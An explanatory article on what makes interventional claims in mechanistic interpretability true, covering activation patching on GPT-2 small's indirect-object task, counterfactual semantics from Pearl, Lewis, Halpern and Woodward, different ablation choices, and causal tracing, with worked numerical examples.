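# Truth conditions of interventional claims in mechanistic interpretability

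## How researchers intervene on neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, by examining the values the network computes along the way. Its central experimental technique is the intervention. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one of the internal values, lets the rest of the computation finish, and compares the output with the one the network gives without the change. The researcher then draws a conclusion about the part of the network that normally supplies the value, for example that it causes a particular behaviour, stores a fact, or carries out a step of an algorithm. These conclusions go beyond the measurement to different degrees, and they are true under different conditions.

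### The forward pass of a transformer

Most interpretability work on language concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. These networks take a text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

The pass begins with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own vector, which the network updates layer by layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

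A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first, and they move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, mixes vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the residual stream. The heads of a layer operate in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so researchers can treat each head as a component with an output of its own. After the heads comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole update as

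$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP. Every value that appears along the way, whether a single number or a vector, is an activation.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream at the final token by one more matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called its logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by their sum gives the probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label the heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

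### The network as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. In the simplest case, the variables can be ordered so that each function uses only earlier values. A forward pass fits this description literally. The variables are the activations, the functions are the network's operations with their trained weights, and the order runs from the first layer to the last. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a network's computation graph is by definition the full causal graph of how it turns inputs into outputs.

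Researchers know the causal graph of a neural network, an advantage few other sciences have. An epidemiologist has to guess at the graph, and can never observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this second difficulty disappears with a network, because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the change and observe both outcomes. The effect of one fully specified intervention on one input can therefore be computed. Disagreement starts when researchers average over many inputs, or when they infer from the effect how the network works without intervention. Researchers also have to choose what counts as a variable. They may choose single neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions in activation space, and the choice affects the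 findings.

An intervention sets one or more of the variables by hand. In the notation of Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, slightly simplified, it is

$$f(x,\ (h_\psi \leftarrow c))$$

which means: run the network on input $x$, hold the activations of the neurons $\psi$ at the values $c$, and compute everything else as usual. Suppose the variable is the output of head 9.9 at the final token. Layers 0 to 8 keep their values, as do the other heads of layer 9 and all the activations at earlier tokens, since tokens only draw on what precedes them. The network recomputes the MLP of layer 9 at the final token, then layers 10 and 11 at that token, then the logits. The weights stay as they were, so the next run is an ordinary one again. (A researcher can also replace the function that computes a variable, instead of fixing its value. What comes later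 in the order changes in the same way.)

### Patching a single activation

Researchers most often take the new value from another run of the same network. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on a different input.

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Each prompt mentions two people, names one of them again as the giver of something, and stops just before the recipient's name. In a shortened example from Sutter and colleagues, "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". Juana is the indirect object and Kristi is the subject.

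Wang and colleagues mainly measure performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object (the right name) minus the logit of the subject (the wrong name). Because probabilities come from exponentiated logits, a difference of $d$ makes the right name $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. This measure leaves out all other words, and the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other continuations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes IOI among its four tasks, required models to produce the name outright, which GPT-2 small did on 92% of the benchmark's IOI sentences.

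A patch needs a second sentence, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to", where the right answer is now Kristi. If each name is a single token, the two sentences have the same length and differ by only one token, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

1. Run the network on the original sentence (the clean run) and save the output of head 9.9 at the final token.
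2. Run it on the altered sentence (the corrupted run) and record the logits.
3. Run it on the altered sentence again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 at the final token with the saved value. This is the patched run.

In all three runs the researcher computes the same quantity, the logit of "Juana" minus the logit of "Kristi". With round numbers invented for illustration, the outcome might look like this:

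| Run | Who gives the mango | Output of head 9.9 | Logit of "Juana" minus logit of "Kristi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Kristi | its own | +3.5 |
| Corrupted | Juana | its own | −3.5 |
| Patched | Juana | from the clean run | −1.5 |

The patch shifts the logit difference by 2 of the 7 units that separate the clean run from the corrupted one, or about 29%. A researcher normally repeats this for every head and many pairs of sentences.

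Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, as here, is called denoising. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now the default way to measure a component's importance. In either direction, a patch can only detect the effects of what differs between the two sentences. Both mango sentences are in English and call for a name, so components that deal with those facts will show no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to alter an IOI sentence and the property that each one traces. For example, swapping the roles of the two names identifies components that handle the identity and position of the indirect object.

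Wang and colleagues also developed path patching, a refinement in which only selected later components receive the new value and the others still receive the old one. They used it to test which heads of GPT-2 small act directly on the logits, taking the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the final layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, whereas patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, which means that those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

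### Origins and related methods

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl considered a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the aspirin's share of the drug's effect, one would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Vig and colleagues applied this method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

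Causal tracing is activation patching with a run corrupted by random noise. Meng and colleagues added the noise to the vectors for the subject of a factual sentence, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored single activations to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". They argued from the results that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

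Causal abstraction compares the network with an explicit algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any algorithm can be written as a causal model. Researchers can therefore make matching replacements in the algorithm and the network and check whether the outputs agree. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use this framework as a common language for the whole field, including activation patching, causal tracing and the analysis of circuits (subsets of components thought to produce a behaviour).

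### Effect, mechanism and abstraction claims

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from such experiments, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

An effect claim is about how a specified intervention affects a model's output. An example is "Replacing head 9.9's direct contribution to the logits with its value from sentences with three unrelated names lowers GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on IOI." This claim is true if the mean logit difference falls.

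A mechanism claim describes how a network produces a behaviour when nobody intervenes. For example, Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences using 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Besides patching, Wang and colleagues examined where the copying heads, which they call Name Mover Heads, attend, and found an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. They also tested whether these heads' weights would reproduce whatever name the heads attend to. The right name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

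An abstraction claim states that a given algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Sutter and colleagues test one with a single internal variable, which records whether the names in an IOI sentence come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. In the mango sentence, the names are Juana, Kristi, Kristi, so the pattern is ABBA and the answer is Juana. For the claim to be true, the network must give the same answers as the algorithm, and something inside it must also correspond to the variable, so that changing this internal counterpart has the same consequences as changing the variable in the algorithm.

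An experiment can establish that a component affects the output without establishing the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a simple case with two components, A and B. In one network, A influences the output only through B. In another, A acts on the output directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A gives the same result in both networks, so it can show that overwriting A changes the output but not whether A works through B alone. Distinguishing the two networks requires path patching.

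The absence of an effect is also inconclusive. If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting A alone changes nothing, even if A is active in every ordinary run. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where knocking out all the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over.

Whole circuits raise the same problem. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit, replacing their outputs with averages meant to carry no information about the task, the circuit still achieved 87% of the full network's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, came closer to the full network's logit difference, with a gap of 0.1 compared to 0.46. Both measurements are correct as claims about the effects of ablation, but at most one of the circuits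 can be the complete set of heads that the network uses. In a more demanding test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full network, then compared the resulting logit differences. For some sets of heads, found by searching for the worst case, these were as much as 3.09 apart, while the intact network's logit difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues concluded that their account of the mechanism still had gaps.

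## When a claim about a single intervention is true

The smallest effect claim concerns one input and one overwritten activation. It has the form "if activation $h$ were set to $v$ on input $x$, the output would be $y$". It is true of a network exactly when a rerun on $x$, with $h$ overwritten by $v$ and everything downstream recomputed, gives $y$:

$$f(x,\ (h \leftarrow v)) = y$$

Philosophers call sentences of this form counterfactuals, because they describe what would happen under a condition that does not hold. A researcher can use the rule above to check such a claim by rerunning the network with the change made.

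### Solving the altered equations

The rule is a special case of the semantics that causal models give to counterfactuals. Galles and Pearl proposed axioms for this semantics in 1998, and *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) states the truth definition. A context assigns values to the variables that are set from outside the model, and equations determine the others. To evaluate "if $Y$ were set to $y$, $X$ would be $x$", we replace the equation for $Y$ with the constant $y$, keep the other equations, and solve them in the given context. The counterfactual is true if $X$ has the value $x$ in every solution.

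In Halpern's forest fire example, lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. If either cause is enough, the forest would have burned without the lightning, but if the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it would not have. The same events happen in both cases, but the equation for the fire differs, so the claim that the forest would have burned without the lightning is true only in the first. In a neural network, the context (the values set from outside the model) is the input, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) spells out for a small network with two hidden layers.

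The words "in every solution" matter for systems with feedback, whose equations may have several solutions or none. If there are none, the counterfactual counts as trivially true. Halpern points out that an acyclic model has exactly one solution, which can be found by solving for the variables in order. A forward pass is acyclic. Text generation feeds each new token back into the network, but the passes can be laid out in sequence to form an acyclic model. Every fully specified claim about an intervention is therefore either true or false, and for each intervention exactly one output makes the claim true.

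Galles and Pearl's composition axiom implies that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Researchers can use this to check patching code, since copying an activation back into the run it came from should not change the output.

Language models usually generate text by drawing each token at random from the predicted probabilities, so an intervention determines the probabilities but not the words. A claim about the words needs to include the random draws among its conditions, for instance by naming a saved random seed. Logits can also differ in their last digits from one run to the next, because computers round the results of arithmetic and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order. This hardly matters for a logit difference of 3.5, but it can matter when two tokens are almost tied for first place or when the effect under study is as small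 as the rounding error.

### A worked example

Take a network with one input, two activations and one output:

$$h_1 = 3x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad y = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2)$$

At $x = 1$, the activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 2. At $x = 0$, everything is 0. The outputs under three interventions on $h_2$ are:

| Input | No intervention | $h_2$ set to 0 | $h_2$ set to 3 | $h_2$ set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
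| $x = 1$ | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can say whether $h_2$ affects the output only after specifying an input and a replacement value. At $x = 1$, setting $h_2$ to 0 raises the output and setting it to 3 lowers it. At $x = 0$, neither setting changes the output, because $h_1$ is 0 and the maximum replaces any negative value with 0. A researcher who tried only these two values at $x = 0$ would correctly report that neither intervention had an effect. But setting $h_2$ to −1, a value it takes without intervention when $x = -1$, does change the output at $x = 0$.

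The maximum is responsible for this. If the output were simply $h_1 - h_2$, lowering $h_2$ by 1 would raise it by 1 on every input. Transformers have nonlinear steps in every layer, so an effect found on one input may well be absent on another. The definition of a causal effect in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* allows for this. It takes the difference between two outcomes, one for each of two values of the cause, in stated background circumstances $B$:

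$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

One could still give "$h_2$ matters" a truth value by reading it as "for some input and some pair of values, $h_2$ makes a difference". *Interventionist counterfactuals* (Briggs, 2012) defines counterfactual dependence between variables in roughly this way. On that reading the sentence is true but weak, since the same is probably true of nearly every component of a trained network. A researcher who reports that an attention head matters usually means something stronger, and has to state that stronger claim.

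### Closeness between possible worlds

The main rival to the causal-model semantics comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On Lewis's version, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in all those closest to the actual world. Whether the conditional is true therefore depends on which worlds count as closest.

In the example network, suppose that $x$ is 1 and somebody asks what the output would be if $h_2$ were 0. Consider three candidates for the closest world:

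- The output is still 2. Only one value differs from the actual run, but the equations for $h_2$ and $y$ both fail.
- The output is 0, because $x$ is 0 as well. Every equation holds, but the input has changed.
- The output is 3. The input is the same, and only the equation for $h_2$ fails.

An intervention produces the third, but similarity alone does not select it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), similarity theorists developed their analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, not to determine which particular ones are true.

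The two approaches agree once the ordering of worlds follows the equations. Halpern proved that every acyclic causal model has a matching possible-worlds structure in which the same counterfactuals are true, and that the converse holds for possible-worlds structures with a suitable ordering of the variables. (He also found a gap in Galles and Pearl's earlier argument for a similar claim.) Halpern's result covers counterfactuals that set particular variables to particular values, which is the form of a fully specified patching claim.

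For claims outside that form, the two accounts can give different truth values. At $x = 1$, consider "if $h_2$ were between 0 and 3, the output would be 2". In the actual run, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 2. Lewis counts the actual world as closer to itself than any other world is, so on his account the sentence is true. The interventionist reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the output to be 2 for every value in that range, so the sentence is false, because setting $h_2$ to 0.5 gives 2.5. The stricter reading suits experiments better. A researcher who says what would happen if a head were "disrupted" also leaves a range of values open, and it would be odd if the claim were true merely because that range includes the head's actual value.

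Briggs extended the causal-model semantics to nested counterfactuals and found that modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", is no longer valid. The example network shows why, if we treat the input as a variable that can be set like any other. At $x = 1$, $h_2$ is 1. It is true that if $h_2$ were set to 1, then if $x$ were set to 2, the output would be 5, because $h_1$ would rise to 6 while $h_2$ stayed at 1. But it is false that if $x$ were set to 2, the output would be 5, because without the first intervention $h_2$ would rise to 2 and the output would be 4. Overwriting an activation with its own value changes no number in the current run, but it cuts the activation off from the input, so it can have no effect on one input and still change the network's behaviour on another.

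### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward sets out what it takes for a change to count as an intervention on one variable and nothing else. An intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ must

1. be the only cause of $X$'s value, so that $X$ no longer depends on its usual causes;
2. not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$;
3. not itself result from something that affects $Y$ by another route;
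4. leave the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, apart from those on the path from $X$ to $Y$.

A doctor who gives patients a drug breaks the second condition if simply being given it makes them feel better. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's dial to match breaks the third, because the dial will still correlate with storms it does not cause.

Overwriting an activation meets the first, second and fourth conditions almost automatically. The edit replaces the function that computes the activation with a constant, changes no other variable directly, and leaves everything that isn't downstream unchanged. A programming error could violate these conditions, for example by overwriting memory that another component also reads.

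The third condition needs care in activation patching, where the replacement value often comes from a second sentence that the researcher wrote to match the first. The original input then influences the replacement value and also affects the output by other routes. This does not matter for a single input, because the researcher compares two runs that differ only in the overwritten activation. Across many inputs, a correlation between the replacement values and the outputs would not isolate the effect of the activation, because the inputs vary too.

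The conditions also depend on which variable the claim is about. Replacing a layer's entire output is a clean intervention on that output, but not on any one property it carries, such as a noun's grammatical number, because other properties may change too.

### Pearl's ladder and the dispute over counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more sceptical about counterfactual claims. They sort interpretability claims by Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. On the first rung, a researcher finds that certain activations predict refusal. On the second, overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses. A third-rung claim is that a certain change to the activations would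 have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it had complied. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second rung and call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second of Pearl's three steps for evaluating a counterfactual, and that the other two need a structural causal model, which patching does not provide. The first step, abduction, infers the unobserved factors from what actually happened. The second, action, sets the variable to its new value. The third, prediction, computes the outcome with the same unobserved factors in place. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activation it has on "The Colosseum is in".

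In medicine this is an obstacle, since a patient who recovered on a drug may have had an unusually strong immune system that nobody measured. A forward pass has no such hidden factors to infer, because the input and the weights determine every activation and the researcher has both. The network is the structural model. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with layer 5 overwritten keeps fixed everything that Pearl's recipe requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the general point that only the available computation limits experiments on artificial networks.

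Joshi and colleagues nearly grant this. They accept that third-rung evidence would support the statement that, for this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal. They also say it is an open question when activation patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. The two always coincide when the intervention is fully specified and the forward pass is deterministic with a known input.

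Questions on the two rungs can have different answers when the output depends on a random draw that nobody recorded. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, which falls below 0.6, so it writes "Yes". Suppose also that an intervention would lower the probability of "Yes", and with it the cutoff, to 50%. A new run under the intervention has a 50% chance of producing "Yes". But the original draw must have been below 0.6, and five sixths of that range is also below 0.5, so the chance that this same run would still have produced "Yes" is about 83%. If the researcher saved the random number, they can check whether it is below 0.5 and so determine whether this run would still have produced "Yes".

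Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "counterfactual", which covers several kinds of claim. It refers to the same prompt under a different intervention in the body of the paper, but to predictions of behaviour on unseen examples in the abstract of the conference version of *Position*. A claim about an untested prompt ("the same patch would stop this new jailbreak too") has a definite truth value, which one more run would reveal, but nobody can run every prompt in advance. Joshi and colleagues are right that success on the tested prompts does not remove this difficulty, but it is the ordinary problem of generalising from a sample.

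Claims about concepts have a different weakness, which is that they do not provide the vector needed for a rerun. For example, "if the model had not recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied" does not specify which activations amount to not recognising harm. Someone has to establish that before rerunning the model, and the answer depends on what the names given to internal variables refer to. Joshi and colleagues give an example from steering, where a researcher adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. The vector may reliably produce refusals and still mix several concepts, so its success does not show that the model has a variable for refusal.

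They also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that patching cannot settle, namely that setting a group of components to zero would have changed the output on a specific input. A single run with those components set to zero is enough to settle this claim, but it doesn't show whether another replacement value would have had the same effect or whether other components could also have produced the behaviour.

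In their survey of the field, Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main annotator to rate 186 claims from 50 papers, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Papers commonly did this by reporting a patching result with a phrase such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The warning is fair, although the count depends on how the annotators translated verbs into rungs. Such phrases go beyond the evidence because they add a claim about a concept or about uniqueness. The counterfactual about the individual run is usually the best-supported part.

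### Naming the system

A claim can be true of one network and false of another, even when the two give the same outputs. Researchers can easily overlook this when they study a simplified version of a network and report the findings as facts about the original. Asiaee treats the original and its compressed or pruned version as separate causal models. To count as faithful, the simplified version has to match the original under corresponding interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

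Suppose the last step of the example network is replaced with $y = \max(0,\ \tfrac{2}{3}h_1)$. Since $h_1$ is $3x$, the output is $\max(0,\ 2x)$, which matches the original on every input, so no test on ordinary inputs could distinguish the two networks. But the output no longer depends on $h_2$. The claim "If $h_2$ were set to 0 at $x = 1$, the output would be 2" is therefore true of the replacement and false of the original, where the output would be 3.

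Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work raises this issue for real language models. The researchers built a replacement model in which transcoders take the place of the MLPs. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output using many features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that these features are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, the researchers also froze the attention patterns at their values from the original run and added correction terms for the remaining error, so that the replacement gives the same output as the original model on that prompt. An attribution graph then shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output.

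The two models match exactly on the prompt because of the correction terms, so the match is not evidence that they would respond alike to an intervention. The correction terms stay constant when a feature changes, but the errors they stand for might change. Freezing attention also removes any effect a feature has by changing where the heads attend.

At $x = 1$, a frozen version of the example network matches the original exactly when nobody intervenes, but it gives the wrong output under some interventions. Because $h_1 - h_2$ is positive on this input, the maximum leaves it unchanged, and freezing that step gives a replacement with $y = h_1 - h_2$. Setting $h_2$ to 0 then yields 3 in both networks, but setting it to 4 yields 0 in the original and −1 in the replacement.

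A researcher has to intervene on the original model to find out whether a claim from an attribution graph also holds for it. Anthropic's researchers did this for parts of their graphs by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and comparing the results with what they expected from the graph. Without that comparison, the graph supports claims about the replacement model but only hypotheses about the original. The same applies to later tools that build on replacement models.

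## What the original activation is replaced with

Researchers often conclude that they removed, knocked out or ablated a component without stating what value replaced its output. But an attention head's output must be replaced with something, because the later layers compute with whatever vector they receive, and even a vector of zeros is an input. "Removing the head" can therefore mean any of several interventions, which can have different effects.

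### Six kinds of ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write the main replacement choices in a common notation. Let $h(x)$ be an activation's value on input $x$, and let $D$ be the population of inputs under study.

| Ablation | Replacement for $h(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the component added nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$ | What if its output stayed at its average and no longer varied with the input? |
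| Resampling | $h(x')$, with $x'$ drawn from $D$ independently of $x$ | What if it responded to some other input? |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with a chosen property altered | What if it responded to an input without that property? |
| Gaussian noise | $h(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | How well does the behaviour survive a random disturbance of this size? |
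| Optimal | $a^*$, a fitted constant | How well could the network do with no information about $x$ from this component? |

Li and Janson introduced the last of these. The constant is the one that keeps the ablated network's output closest to the original output, on average over the population:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\ (h \leftarrow a)),\ f(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

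The choice matters even in the small network with $h_1 = 3x$, $h_2 = x$ and $y = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2)$. Suppose the population consists of three equally likely inputs, −1, 1 and 3, and we ablate $h_2$:

| Replacement for $h_2$ | Output at $x = -1$ | Output at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 3$ | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Zero (0) | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3.33 |
| Mean (1) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1.33 |
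| Resampling (−1, 1 or 3) | 0 | 4, 2 or 0 | 10, 8 or 6 | 3.11 |
| Optimal (2) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.67 |

Zero ablation makes $h_2$ look five times as important as optimal ablation does. At $x = 1$, even the direction of the effect depends on the ablation method. Zero ablation raises the output, mean ablation leaves it unchanged, and optimal ablation lowers it.

The population also affects what an ablation deletes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the population. If every sentence in the population calls for a name, a component's signal that a name comes next survives both methods, but zero ablation deletes it. With resampling, the claim is also about an average over many replacement values. Asiaee makes the distribution of interventions part of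 the quantity to be estimated, so changing the distribution changes the claim being tested.

### Ambiguous manipulations

Other sciences have the same problem. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol causes heart disease but do not know that total cholesterol has two parts, LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the example, each part is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one is high.

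Someone then asks how likely heart disease would be if a treatment set total cholesterol to medium. The probability is 0.8 if the treatment makes LDL high and HDL low, but 0.1 if it does the reverse. The example's figures imply a rate of 0.48 in the untreated population, so the same change in total cholesterol can raise or lower the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. One can answer by giving the whole range, by weighting the possibilities with prior probabilities, or by saying "can't tell". A randomised trial would produce a single number, which Spirtes and Scheines consider misleading because the trial would not reveal that the number depends on how the treatment worked.

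An ambiguous manipulation can still have a determinate effect. In a second version of the example, the manipulation is as ambiguous as before, but both routes to medium cholesterol lead to the same probability of heart disease, 0.3.

Epidemiologists have argued about how precise a causal claim must be. In 2008 Hernán and Taubman objected that studies estimating how many deaths obesity causes do not specify which interventions on body mass index they compare (abstract quoted on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2015). People can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, for instance, and the effect on mortality may differ. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* replies that, on this view, epidemiologists could study only interventions and would have to stop treating states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes.

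In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) also defends causal claims about such states. He interprets "setting $X$ to $x$" as an ideal intervention that may be impossible in practice but still helps predict the effects of possible ones. Suppose a diet $I$ changes cholesterol $X$ with strength $a$, cholesterol changes life expectancy $Y$ with strength $b$, and the diet affects $Y$ only through $X$. In a linear model, the diet's effect on $Y$ is $a \times b$. Nobody can set cholesterol directly, so $b$ is a theoretical quantity, but with suitably normalised variables it is an upper bound on the effect of any such diet.

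Setting a head's output to a stated vector is unambiguous, because the vector fixes every number the head passes on. But many vectors fit the description "a value that carries no information about the task", just as different combinations of HDL and LDL count as medium cholesterol. Pearl's defence does not help here, since even an ideal intervention sets the variable to some value, and "removed" is not a value that an activation can have. Hernán and Taubman's demand is easy to meet, because an interpretability researcher can report the replacement formula, whereas an epidemiologist may have no record of how each person reached a given weight. If a researcher tries several formulas and they all give about the same result, the effect of removing the component is determinate in Spirtes and Scheines's sense, and the less specific description does no harm.

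### Deleting information and inserting it

On IOI, the results differ widely between replacement methods. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how much the output changed. For the median component, optimal ablation changed the output 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as counterfactual ablation.

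Li and Janson explain the gap by distinguishing two effects of a replacement. It deletes the information the original activation carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the small network, for example, resampling at $x = 1$ may set $h_2$ to 3, its value at $x = 3$, while $h_1$ keeps its value for $x = 1$. The output falls to 0, although the network gives 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$. The two activations are inconsistent, since no ordinary input produces both.

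Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of $x$, which means it deletes all information about the input. Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation are total. Adding Gaussian noise is not total, because $h(x)$ is still part of the sum, and neither is counterfactual ablation, because $\pi(x)$ usually shares most of its words with $x$. Among total ablations, the optimal constant gives the smallest average change, because the loss from a random replacement that is independent of the input is an average of the losses from various constants, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any excess over this minimum comes from spoofing, and that spoofing accounts for most of what the older total ablations measure.

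This is a good argument for optimal ablation if the question is how much the network depends on a component for information about the particular input, but optimal ablation is not the right choice for every question. A constant fitted to IOI sentences can carry any information that all IOI sentences share. If a head only signalled that a name comes next, the fitted constant would send the same signal and the head would seem to do nothing. A researcher studying how the network detects that a name is due needs a replacement that removes the signal.

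### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing experiments show how much can depend on these choices. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 factual statements that it completed correctly. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the vectors of the tokens in the prompt's subject before the first layer, with noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset a chosen activation to its clean value.

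Let $o$ be the right answer, "Seattle", and let $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ be its probabilities in the three runs. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the activation $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The correct answer's average probability fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% in the corrupted run, a drop that Meng and colleagues report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. This location was surprising because several words may still come between the subject and the answer.

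To find out which parts of the network were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP layers brought back 6.6 points, whereas attention layers brought back only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They then restored the residual stream at an early layer while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so the restored information had to pass through MLPs to be useful.

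The size of these effects depends on the noise. Noise of one standard deviation did too little damage for tracing to work. Uniform noise and noise matched to the statistics of real tokens gave usable traces with smaller effects. Individual facts also departed from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was the first word of the subject.

### From an effect to a place of storage

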